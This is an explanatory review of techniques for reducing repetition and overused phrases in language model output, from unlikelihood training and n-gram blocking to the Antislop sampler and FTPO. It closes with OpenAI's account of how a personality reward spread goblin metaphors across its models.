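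Training with a loss that favours recall also gives more room to adjust the model's output at decoding time. Verine and colleagues trained models on the multiplication task with several values of α and ran each one at temperatures from 0.1 to 5. The precision-recall curves for high values of α lay outside those for low values, so a model trained for recall and then run at a lower temperature did better than a model trained for precision did at any temperature. On stories, lowering the temperature could also bring the models trained with the new losses to about the precision of the ordinary model while keeping more of their recall. However, the multiplication model had only four layers and its task had a known set of correct answers. The Olmo results on MathQA show how much precision the same approach can lose on a harder task.

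## Repetition in early models: unlikelihood training versus blocking repeated phrases

Greedy decoding always picks the model's top-ranked token, so if that token continues a repetition, changing the temperature won't help. A developer must either override the ranking during decoding or train the model to rank tokens differently. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) made the first well-known claim that a new training objective beat the decoding fixes of the time. The evidence was weaker than the claim, and later studies found that much of the benefit disappears when the model samples its words. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so their repetition rates don't describe current models.

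### How loops form, and two ways to break them

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, then had it continue 50-word openings for 100 words. Under greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Beam search was worse, at 52%. In one continuation, about the languages in a song, the model wrote "Portuguese" over and over. The model also predicted recent words too often when its context was human text instead of its own output. Its top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

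Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, showed why a model that starts repeating a sentence has difficulty stopping. They repeatedly copied a sentence into the context and measured the probability of its tokens. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than at their first appearance. The probabilities rose with each copy until they levelled off, even when the sentence was a string of random words. They rose fastest for sentences that had a high probability at the start, which are the sentences that greedy and beam search produce.

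One remedy at the time was n-gram blocking. The decoder records the n-grams it has written and gives zero probability to any token that would complete one of them a second time. With n = 4, a decoder that has written "we're going to crash" can write "we're going to" again but can't follow it with "crash". *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) traces the three-word version to summarisation research, where human summaries almost never contain the same trigram twice. Like n-gram counts, blocking misses paraphrased repeats, and it also prevents longer texts from legitimately repeating names and set phrases.

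The other remedy was nucleus (top-p) sampling. Choosing words at random can take the model out of a loop, and it also makes loops less likely to start because the sentences are less predictable. In the Wikitext-103 experiment, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the share of four-word sequences that were repeats from 27% to 1.5%.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck and colleagues argued that these remedies leave the real fault, the model's probabilities, in place. Their token-level loss adds a penalty to ordinary likelihood training:

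loss = −log p(x) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c)).

Here x is the correct next token, and the sum runs over the unwanted candidates c, which are all the earlier tokens in the text except x. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a candidate with probability 0.5 adds −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore falls mainly on repeats that the model is likely to produce.

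Likelihood training already lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to its probability. When unlikelihood training penalizes a single candidate token, the added term multiplies the reduction in that token's score by 1 + α, so α = 1 doubles it. If the candidate's probability is above one half, the update at α = 1 also raises the scores of all the other tokens.

The token-level loss has two weaknesses. It penalises common words such as "the" just because they occurred earlier, and it trains only on human text, which contains almost no loops. The sequence-level version addresses both. The model greedily continues an opening, and the loss adds −log(1 − p) for each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram in the continuation. Half of the updates use this loss and half use the original one. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough, compared with up to 150,000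 in the initial training.

### The comparison on Wikipedia text

The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats, along with perplexity on human text.

| Training | Greedy | Beam search | Top-p 0.9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 0.4% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 0.03% | 25.4 |
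| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 0.07% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | | |

Under greedy and beam search, unlikelihood training removed most of the repetition with little increase in perplexity. But the ordinary model, sampled with top-p at 0.9, repeated itself about as rarely as the best unlikelihood model did with beam search. Blocking repeated four-grams would reduce this measure to zero by design, so the case for training depended on human judgment.

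Raters saw an opening with two continuations and chose the more natural one. The table gives the win rate of the model trained with both loss functions and decoded with beam search, with wins and losses in brackets.

| Ordinary model decoded with | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 82% (41–9) | – |
| Top-p 0.9 | 59% (47–33) | 83% (30–6) |
| Beam search with 4-gram blocking | 60% (50–34) | 74% (25–9) |

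The crowd workers' preference was statistically significant only against plain beam search. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one with top-p about one time in seven, and as large as the one with blocking about one time in ten. Both expert results were significant, but they came from only 36 and 34 judgments. The experts were language researchers who didn't know which model had written each text.

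Welleck and colleagues also did little tuning of the decoding baselines. Raters saw top-p sampling only at 0.9 and blocking only at four words. The automatic tests added top-p at 0.3 and top-k sampling at 3 and 50, but no values in between. At 0.9, the ordinary model used 26,900 different words, compared with 19,800 for human writers, and Welleck and colleagues concede that such settings may be too loose. Raters might have preferred text sampled at a value such as 0.7. The study also left out soft repetition penalties, and no rater judged the unlikelihood model under top-p sampling. The experiment showed that unlikelihood training greatly improves beam search, but left open whether it outperforms a well-chosen decoder.

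Sequence-level unlikelihood training also worked on an existing model, cutting repetition in a medium-sized GPT-2 from 51% to 4% under greedy decoding. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles cut repetition only to 46%, but it gave a better perplexity, 15.8 compared with 18.5 for unlikelihood training.

### Dialogue, and faults that blocking can't catch

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the loss to other faults. In long answers to questions, it cut repeated n-grams from 62% to 5.5%. F1, a measure of word overlap with human answers, rose from 0.130 to 0.183. Raters significantly preferred these answers to those of the ordinary model, but the comparison didn't include blocking.

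Li and colleagues also used the loss to reduce overuse of common words, which a blocking rule can't detect because it can happen without any phrase repeating. The loss penalises each generated word according to how much more often it appears in the model's text than in human text. The most common words made up 40% of human replies and 49% of the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training with α at 100 reduced the model's share to 43%, with an F1 of 0.190, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.199. Top-p sampling with p at 0.5 reduced the share to 42.5%, with an F1 of 0.160. They tried five values of p, which makes this a fairer comparison than the 2019 one on Wikipedia text. However, F1 measures word overlap with one particular human reply, so it favours predictable decoding over sampling.

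When people chatted with these models, both the ordinary and the unlikelihood-trained versions used beam search with trigram blocking. People significantly preferred the unlikelihood-trained version, so the training gave a benefit beyond that of blocking.

Unlikelihood training can also target contradictions, given labelled examples. If a speaker has said they don't like running, "I love running" contradicts that statement while sharing many of its words. The ordinary model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one in only 18% of pairs. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78%, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. No n-gram rule could do this, but a classifier that re-ranks finished replies might. Li and colleagues didn't compare their model with one.

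*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) had already compared control through training with control during decoding, one attribute at a time. In conditional training, the researchers labelled each training reply with its level of an attribute and gave the model the label as an extra input, so a developer could later request a level. In weighted decoding, they added a bonus or penalty to the scores of words with a given feature. An infinite penalty on words that would repeat an n-gram is the same as blocking the repetition.

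| Attribute | Conditional training | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Failed | Worked, with a large gain in human ratings |
| Use of rare words | Narrow range, sensible replies | Wide range, nonsense at the extremes |
| Relevance to the last message | Almost no effect | Raised measured relevance but not ratings |
| Asking questions | Any rate from 1% to 98% | Some replies such as "What???????" |

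Conditional training failed on repetition because the human conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. Sequence-level unlikelihood avoids this problem by having the model generate the repetitive examples itself. For rare words, the stronger control at decoding was worth some risk. Crowd workers found conversations from two weighted-decoding settings more interesting than those from a model with repetition control alone in 76% and 84% of comparisons, compared with 56% for conditional training.

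The two methods could also interfere with each other. A model trained to ask questions in every reply did so only 80% of the time once the decoder penalised repeated word pairs, because the penalty discouraged common openings such as "do you". When See and colleagues used the penalty only to re-rank the candidates after beam search had finished, the rate rose to 99.5%, with slightly more repetition.

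### Whether the gains survive sampling

Lagutin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to unlikelihood training. Their reward was 1 minus the share of repeated four-token sequences, so developers don't have to decide which tokens to penalise. On the small GPT-2 with greedy decoding, repetition was 5.6% with unlikelihood training alone and between 0.5% and 0.9% with their method. With top-p sampling at 0.9, repetition was 0.6% to 0.7% for both, so adding reinforcement learning had almost no effect.

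Xu and colleagues made a more direct attack on the way loops strengthen themselves. Their method, DITTO, fills a training example with copies of one sentence and uses the loss

−log(1 − |pₙ − λ · pₙ₋₁|),

where pₙ is a token's probability in the nth repetition and the optimiser treats pₙ₋₁ as fixed. With λ = 0.5, each copy should be half as likely as the one before. If a token had probability 0.8 in the previous copy, the loss is zero at 0.4 and 0.51 at 0.8. DITTO mixes these updates equally with ordinary training on human text, so that the model still learns to repeat names and set phrases.

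The Wikitext-103 experiment was re-run with greedy decoding and with top-p sampling at 0.9. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, with a maximum score of 1.

| Training | Greedy: repeats | Greedy: MAUVE | Top-p: repeats | Top-p: MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 0.34 | 1.4% | 0.94 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.48 | 0.08% | 0.94 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 0.77 | 0.98% | 0.96 |

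Human text had 1.1% repeats. Under greedy decoding, unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but the continuations from unlikelihood training often had little to do with the opening, which fits its much lower MAUVE score. Ranking the two methods by repeated n-grams alone would have put the worse one first. DITTO also lowered perplexity from 25.7 to 24.3, while unlikelihood training raised it slightly.

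Switching the ordinary model from greedy decoding to top-p sampling improved its output more than any of the new training objectives improved greedy output. Training still helped somewhat with top-p sampling, where raters preferred DITTO to the ordinary model in 65% of comparisons and to unlikelihood training in 62%. Both results were significant.

### Contrastive search loses its training step

Sampling has a weakness of its own, since a random choice can take the text off topic. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) introduced contrastive search, which avoids repetition without randomness. At each step the decoder considers the k most probable tokens, usually three to ten, and picks the one with the highest value of

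(1 − α) · p(v) − α · (greatest similarity between v and any earlier token).

The similarity measure compares the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each token in its context. Suppose α is 0.6 and one candidate has probability 0.6 and similarity 0.95, while another has probability 0.2 and similarity 0.4. They score −0.33 and −0.16, so the decoder picks the less probable token.

Contrastive search originally came with a training step. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 gives all tokens very similar representations. This makes the similarity term nearly the same for every candidate, so the method behaves like greedy decoding. The extra training spread the representations apart. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) checked 38 models in 16 languages and found the problem only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2, so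 the other models didn't need the training step.

With the large GPT-2 and no extra training, raters preferred contrastive search to top-p sampling in 64% of comparisons and top-p in 20%, with the rest neutral. They rated contrastive search about as highly as human text. It also beat top-p in all 16 languages. The raters saw top-p text only at p = 0.95, the value with the best MAUVE score in preliminary tests. Su and Collier varied the settings in an automatic test, where contrastive search gave the best balance between MAUVE and coherence. However, they measured coherence by how probable another model found the text, and repetitive loops from greedy decoding score better on that measure than contrastive search.

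Contrastive search saves on training but requires more computation at decoding. It must run the model on every candidate to get its representation, so with k = 5 it processes about five times as many tokens as greedy decoding. It also needs access to the model's internals.

### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced repetition with the ordinary likelihood loss. They fine-tuned models for 20 passes over 2,000 text sequences of 256 tokens each, until the training loss was close to zero. This made greedy decoding much better, although such extreme overfitting normally ruins a model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the table shows the share of continuations that raters found at least as good as the original human text. The last column shows the share of distinct tokens in the last 96 tokens of the longer texts.

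| Model and decoding | 128-token texts | 256-token texts | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy | 35.0% | 25.6% | 34.5% |
| Original, top-p | 50.5% | 38.5% | 57.0% |
| Hyperfitted, greedy | 50.1% | 42.9% | 62.6% |

Hyperfitting matched sampling on the shorter texts and beat it on the longer ones. Carlsson and colleagues point out that sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the risk of looping grows with length. The top-p baseline again had a single configuration (p = 0.9, temperature 0.7 and the 50 most likely tokens), and the study didn't test repetition penalties or contrastive search.

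Fewer than 2% of the models' texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the 2,000 training sequences, and blocking such overlaps hardly changed the ratings, so the models weren't just copying. The effect also differed from that of lowering the temperature, which can't change the tokens greedy decoding picks, so the models' ranking of tokens must have improved.

This result complicates the 2019 diagnosis that the likelihood objective is at fault, because the same objective can also reduce repetition. It fits a narrower part of the argument, that ordinary training focuses too little on the model's top-ranked predictions. It is still unclear why hyperfitting works. Shuffling the training sequences was enough to change about 30% of the model's top predictions, and models trained on news did much better than models trained on fiction.

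Hyperfitting also worsened perplexity on unseen text, from 13 to 103, because the model gives very little probability to any token except the most likely one. Plain sampling from such a model may produce nearly the same text every time, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who wants varied answers.

### What remains in use

Repetition is rarer now but still occurs. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of the outputs that recent models produced without a set topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's.

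For open-ended text, top-p sampling and repetition penalties have lasted better than strict n-gram blocking. Researchers are still studying when these methods fail, as in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods designed for exact repeats can miss loops in reasoning models. The case for training is stronger in tasks such as translation and transcription, where random choices introduce errors. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, argues that developers shouldn't treat degeneration as only a decoding failure.

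The original unlikelihood loss now appears mostly as background in research on newer methods. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) notes that such losses often worsen perplexity. Preference tuning still uses the idea of training a model against its own unwanted outputs. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) pairs repetitive texts with repaired versions and trains models to prefer the repaired ones. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) corrects only the token where an unwanted phrase begins.

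## Overused words and phrases: ban lists, backtracking, fine-tuning and OpenAI's goblins

A model can overuse a phrase without repeating it within any one text. If it names the heroine "Elara" in story after story, each story may be fine on its own, and a repetition penalty won't help because it only applies within a single text. Such patterns are widely known as "slop". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tested four remedies on the same lists of overused patterns, two at decoding and two in training. The better decoding method removed every listed pattern with no loss of measured quality, but with the longest list, generating text took about 25 times as much compute. The better training method removed 83% to 92% of the patterns in the main tests and required no extra compute for each output. It trained the model on examples that the decoding method had produced.

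OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 and 2026, when its models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward used in training. The next model was already in training by then, so OpenAI added a sentence to the prompt to suppress the goblins.

### Measuring overuse

Paech and colleagues gave each model 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit and counted the words, word pairs and word triples in the resulting stories. For the pairs and triples they skipped stopwords such as "the" and "her". Each pattern p has an overuse ratio:

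ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text / frequency of p in human text.

The human frequencies for single words came from wordfreq, a library of general word counts, and those for word pairs and triples came from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. For Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs".

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that readers see a word often. If "Elara" made up one word in 100 million in human writing, a ratio of 85,513 would mean the model used it about once every 1,200 words. If the name were ten times rarer in human writing, the same ratio would mean about once every 12,000 words. The ratios for single words also reflect genre as well as overuse, because wordfreq counts words in writing of all kinds. "Stammered" has a ratio of 2,043, but human novels would also have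 a ratio well above 1 for it.

Many models overuse the same words and phrases. Paech and colleagues listed the most overused patterns of 67 models and found "flickered" on 98.5% of the lists and "voice barely whisper" on 68.7%. One version of Mistral Small, a French open model, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. Models in the same family had the most similar lists, so Paech and colleagues build a new list for each model they try to correct. Their list for Gemma had 2,000 patterns, made up of 1,000 single words, 500 word pairs and 500 word triples.

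### Why banning tokens removes innocent words

The simplest remedy is a ban list, which Paech and colleagues enforced by subtracting 100 from a token's score. But most words and phrases on the list are longer than one token, and the ban applies to the first token. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" removes every word that begins with the token "cat". Banning "voice barely above a whisper" would likewise remove "voice".

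Instead banning the last token, "atonic", would cause a different problem. The model would already have written "cat" and would have to continue that fragment some other way, as with "mortg" in the example of the 30-year loan.

Token banning does more damage to writing quality as the ban list grows. The original Gemma model scored 67.8 out of 100 for writing quality, but only 28 when token banning was applied with 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues consider the method unusable even at 2,000. The failures included severe repetition, misspellings and incoherent sentences. However, token banning takes almost no computation.

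Other decoding methods fail to target overused phrases for different reasons. DRY penalizes repetition within a text, so it can't detect a phrase that appears once in every story. XTC removes the most probable tokens when their probability exceeds a threshold, whether or not the model overuses them. A developer can also ask the model in the prompt to avoid certain words, but Paech and colleagues warn that naming the words can make the model more likely to use them.

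### Backtracking to where the phrase began

The Antislop Sampler waits until a complete pattern has appeared. The program generates text normally and checks it against the list as it goes. When it finds a match, it returns to the pattern's first token, reduces that token's probability and draws again from there. The new probability is

p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s),

where s is the ban strength, from 0 for no effect to 1 for what amounts to a complete ban. The redraw uses min-p filtering, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This stops the decoder from replacing a cliché with something incoherent.

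Backtracking is a local form of rejection, and it suppresses harmless words much less than token banning does. Suppose "cat" has probability 0.5 and is followed half the time by "atonic" to form "catatonic". Token banning removes every word beginning with "cat". Discarding and redrawing whole outputs would give the harmless "cat" words a share of 0.25/0.75, or one third, if everything else were equal. Backtracking with a complete ban on "cat" in the redraw gives them 0.25, because they can appear only on the first draw. However, backtracking keeps the text before the pattern, so it can't revise an opening that leads naturally to the cliché.

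A ban strength below 1 lets the sampler keep a listed word when there is no good replacement. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The ban strength is 0.2, and min-p discards tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The sampler reduces "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" is still about a twentieth as probable, so min-p discards it and the sampler picks "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the match at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

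In a story where "tapestry" had a probability of 0.3 and another word had 0.1, the same ban strength would reduce "tapestry" to 0.003, and min-p would discard it. The soft ban therefore removes a word when the model gives other words substantial probability, and keeps it when its probability is close to 1. At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" in the essay would fall to about 0.0001, and the model would pick "Mural" five times in six. But in tests by Paech and colleagues, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary writing and still let a listed phrase through when they told the model to use it exactly three times in a story. An explicit request presumably gives the phrase a higher probability than the essay prompt gives "Tapestry".

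The sampler also accepts regular expressions, which describe patterns with variable parts. Paech and colleagues used them to remove every match for the "It's not X, it's Y" construction from a small Qwen model's output. A list of fixed phrases could not do this, because X and Y change each time.

### Turning the sampler's corrections into training data

Each time the sampler backtracks, the program records a training example consisting of the prompt and the text up to where the pattern began, the token that began it, and the alternatives that passed min-p filtering. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model on many such examples so that it begins these patterns less often without the backtracking sampler.

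This is a delicate change because the rejected token is often the model's first choice. Its score has to fall a long way, and a large change to one score can disturb others. The FTPO loss has three parts:

L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget.

The first part raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. For a chosen token c and a rejected token r, let Δ be the score of c minus the score of r. The penalty is

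log(1 + e^(m − Δ)),

where m is a margin. FTPO averages this over the chosen tokens and gives less weight to those that are already close to the margin. Once a chosen token leads by m, its weight is zero and it no longer affects training. The default margin is 2, at which the chosen token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected one.

The second part penalises the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens only when they move more than a threshold τ from the reference model, and the penalty is the square of the excess. The third part penalises the square of any movement in the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary. Together, these let a few scores move while keeping the rest nearly unchanged.

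The limits apply to scores instead of probabilities because softmax makes each token's probability depend on every token's score. If "Elara" has a probability of 0.6 and training reduces it to zero, every other token becomes 2.5 times as probable even if its score hasn't changed. A KL penalty would penalize these increases and push on unrelated scores. A penalty on the scores themselves doesn't have this side effect.

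Paech and colleagues tested two of these safeguards by switching them off or strengthening them. They trained Gemma on 10,000 examples, aiming for the chosen tokens to score higher than the rejected one 95% of the time. The original model scored 67.8 for writing quality.

| FTPO setting | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Change in rejected token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
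| Margin effectively off | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No limit on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Strong limit on chosen and rejected tokens | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

Without the margin, the model stopped using almost all the listed patterns but ended up repeating single words. With the strong limit, training reached only 74% of its target comparisons and left nearly half the patterns in place. Developers can therefore use these settings to choose between stronger suppression and less risk to the writing, as they can with ban strength at decoding, but each new setting needs another training run.

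### Why DPO did more damage with the same pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also train on these final-token pairs. It raises one chosen token relative to the rejected one in each example, whereas FTPO raises several at once. DPO can keep widening the gap after the chosen token already scores higher, and it has no separate term to limit changes to the other tokens' scores. Earlier research also found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

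In DPO, the only control on the size of the changes is a constant, β, which ties the tuned model to the reference model. A low β lets the scores drift far from the reference, and a high one stops the model from learning. Paech and colleagues found that scores kept diverging throughout DPO training but stayed close to the reference under FTPO. They hypothesize that this explains most of the difference in damage. Removing either the margin or the limit on the target tokens from FTPO also caused severe damage, which supports their hypothesis.

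The settings in the main tests put DPO at a disadvantage. Both methods trained until the chosen tokens won in 85% of examples, with β at 0.1. In a separate test, DPO's writing quality fell substantially after the win rate passed 40%, while FTPO could approach 100% with little harm. On a 1,000-pattern list, raising β to 1.0 kept DPO's loss of quality below 1%, but DPO then removed only 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO removed 94.4% with a similarly small loss, so better tuning of DPO narrows FTPO's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

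### Results on the same lists

The table compares the two training methods. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of 1,000 stories. Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition is more likely to appear. Diversity combines several counts of distinct words and phrases, with the original model set at 100. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

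| Model | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
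| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO beat DPO on all six measures at every list size tested. The difference was greatest in long stories, where DPO with 8,000 patterns scored barely half as much as the original model.

The Antislop Sampler, which works during decoding, removed 100% of the patterns when it banned them completely, and GPT-5 rated the resulting text slightly above the original model's. A developer who wants the model to be able to write about tapestries needs a softer ban. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about as much as FTPO did.

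With FTPO and a list of 2,000 patterns, Gemma lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories, which doesn't fit the summary's claim that performance stayed level or improved. Oddly, the MMLU drop disappeared with 8,000 patterns. DPO's MMLU scores also recovered as the list grew, so the cause may be the training data for the shorter lists rather than either method's loss function.

The method also worked less well on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model and the largest of the three tested. Llama was one of the models that start to repeat themselves after preference training, which Paech and colleagues avoided by training only the final layer, the one that turns the model's internal state into token scores. FTPO then removed only 66% of a 1,000-pattern list, and writing quality fell from 64.3 to 63.2. On Mistral Small, it removed 89% of a list of the same size, and writing quality rose from 72.9 to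 74.6. FTPO therefore achieved about 90% suppression on two of the three models.

### What the quality scores leave out

Only GPT-5 rated the stories, and Paech and colleagues leave human ratings to future work. GPT-5 scored each story for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. These criteria detect damage from a clumsy ban well, so the evidence that quality collapses under token banning is convincing. They are much less suited to measuring the benefit of removing slop, because GPT-5 judged each story separately.

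The suppression figures also count only patterns on the list. A model that can no longer write "Elara" may start overusing another name. The Antislop pipeline can run a second round to find patterns that become common after the first ban, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern run added no new ones in that round. There is some evidence that new overused patterns didn't simply replace the banned ones. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by the patterns they overuse, the FTPO-tuned Gemma was closer to the human authors than any other model.

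Paech and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on 96 prompts from a different writing benchmark and got similar results. Both sets of prompts asked for fiction, though, and they note that professional writing has other overused phrases and would need its own list.

### The price of going back

Every time the sampler backtracks, it throws away tokens the model has already generated. With a long list, this can happen hundreds of times in one text. On a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, the sampler reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

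If throughput falls to 31% of its former level, each output takes about 3.2 times as long to generate, and at 4% it takes 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case values, because few applications need such long lists and their program checks the text only after generating a chunk of tokens. Building the check into the inference software would waste less work. A list of twenty phrases should slow generation far less, though they give no figure for one.

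FTPO adds no computation per output, but the sampler has to produce its training data first. Suppose the pipeline generates 2,000 ordinary stories to build the list and another 2,000 with the sampler, which uses 25 times as much computation per story. The total is equivalent to generating 52,000 ordinary stories. Continuing to use the sampler would add the computation of 24 ordinary stories to each story delivered, so FTPO uses less computation overall after about 2,200 stories. With a 1,000-pattern list, the sampler uses only 3.2 times as much computation as ordinary generation, and the figure rises to about 3,800. Fine-tuning adds to both totals, but Paech and colleagues keep the addition small by training only the last few layers for a single pass over the examples.

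FTPO is therefore much cheaper for a service that produces millions of texts. The sampler is better for someone who writes a few hundred stories, changes the ban list often or can't tolerate a single banned phrase. A developer could also run the sampler on a model already trained with FTPO, where it would have only about a tenth as many patterns to catch.

### How a reward for nerdiness spread goblins

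FTPO changes the scores of particular tokens without identifying why the model came to favour them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, the company checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and none of the usual test scores or training measurements had revealed it.

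The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. The personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions under Nerdy were 3,881% more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, or about 40 times as common.

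The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. During reinforcement learning, a reward scored how well answers fitted the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Nobody had intended this, but mentioning goblins was one way to sound playful, and the reward did not distinguish the playful style from this way of achieving it.

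OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins in training samples rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company describes a feedback loop that could then have spread the habit further. Reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the next model more likely to write about goblins too. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

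The habit seems to have spread unevenly among users. The newsletter Learn AI Repeat reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 737% in the "Quirky" personality, 265% in "Friendly" and 64% in the default, but fell in "Efficient" and "Professional". These figures come from a secondary source and concern live use rather than training samples, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account. They do indicate that a prompt asking for a sober style could still keep goblin mentions down.

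The evidence that the reward was the original cause is good but indirect. OpenAI doesn't describe training the same model with and without the reward, which would have been the clearest test. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but removing the source of two-thirds of them would have lowered the total whatever the cause. The increase in GPT-5.5 is more informative, because that model never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

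*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, uses a small experiment to question the explanation. Its author asked several models ten times each whether goblins were good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" every time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and "good" every time with the prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The author argues that a habit learned from human feedback should have appeared without the prompt too. But a model's opinion of goblins is a poor measure of how often it uses them as metaphors. The experiment is better evidence that the prompt can change how a model writes about goblins.

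### A sentence in the prompt until the next model

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Both changes affect training, so they could help only models that hadn't yet gone through it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt.

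The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Readers discovered it in Codex's public code before OpenAI had explained the problem. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. According to an Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot, the full prompt was about 3,500 words long, and the prompts for earlier models had no such sentence.

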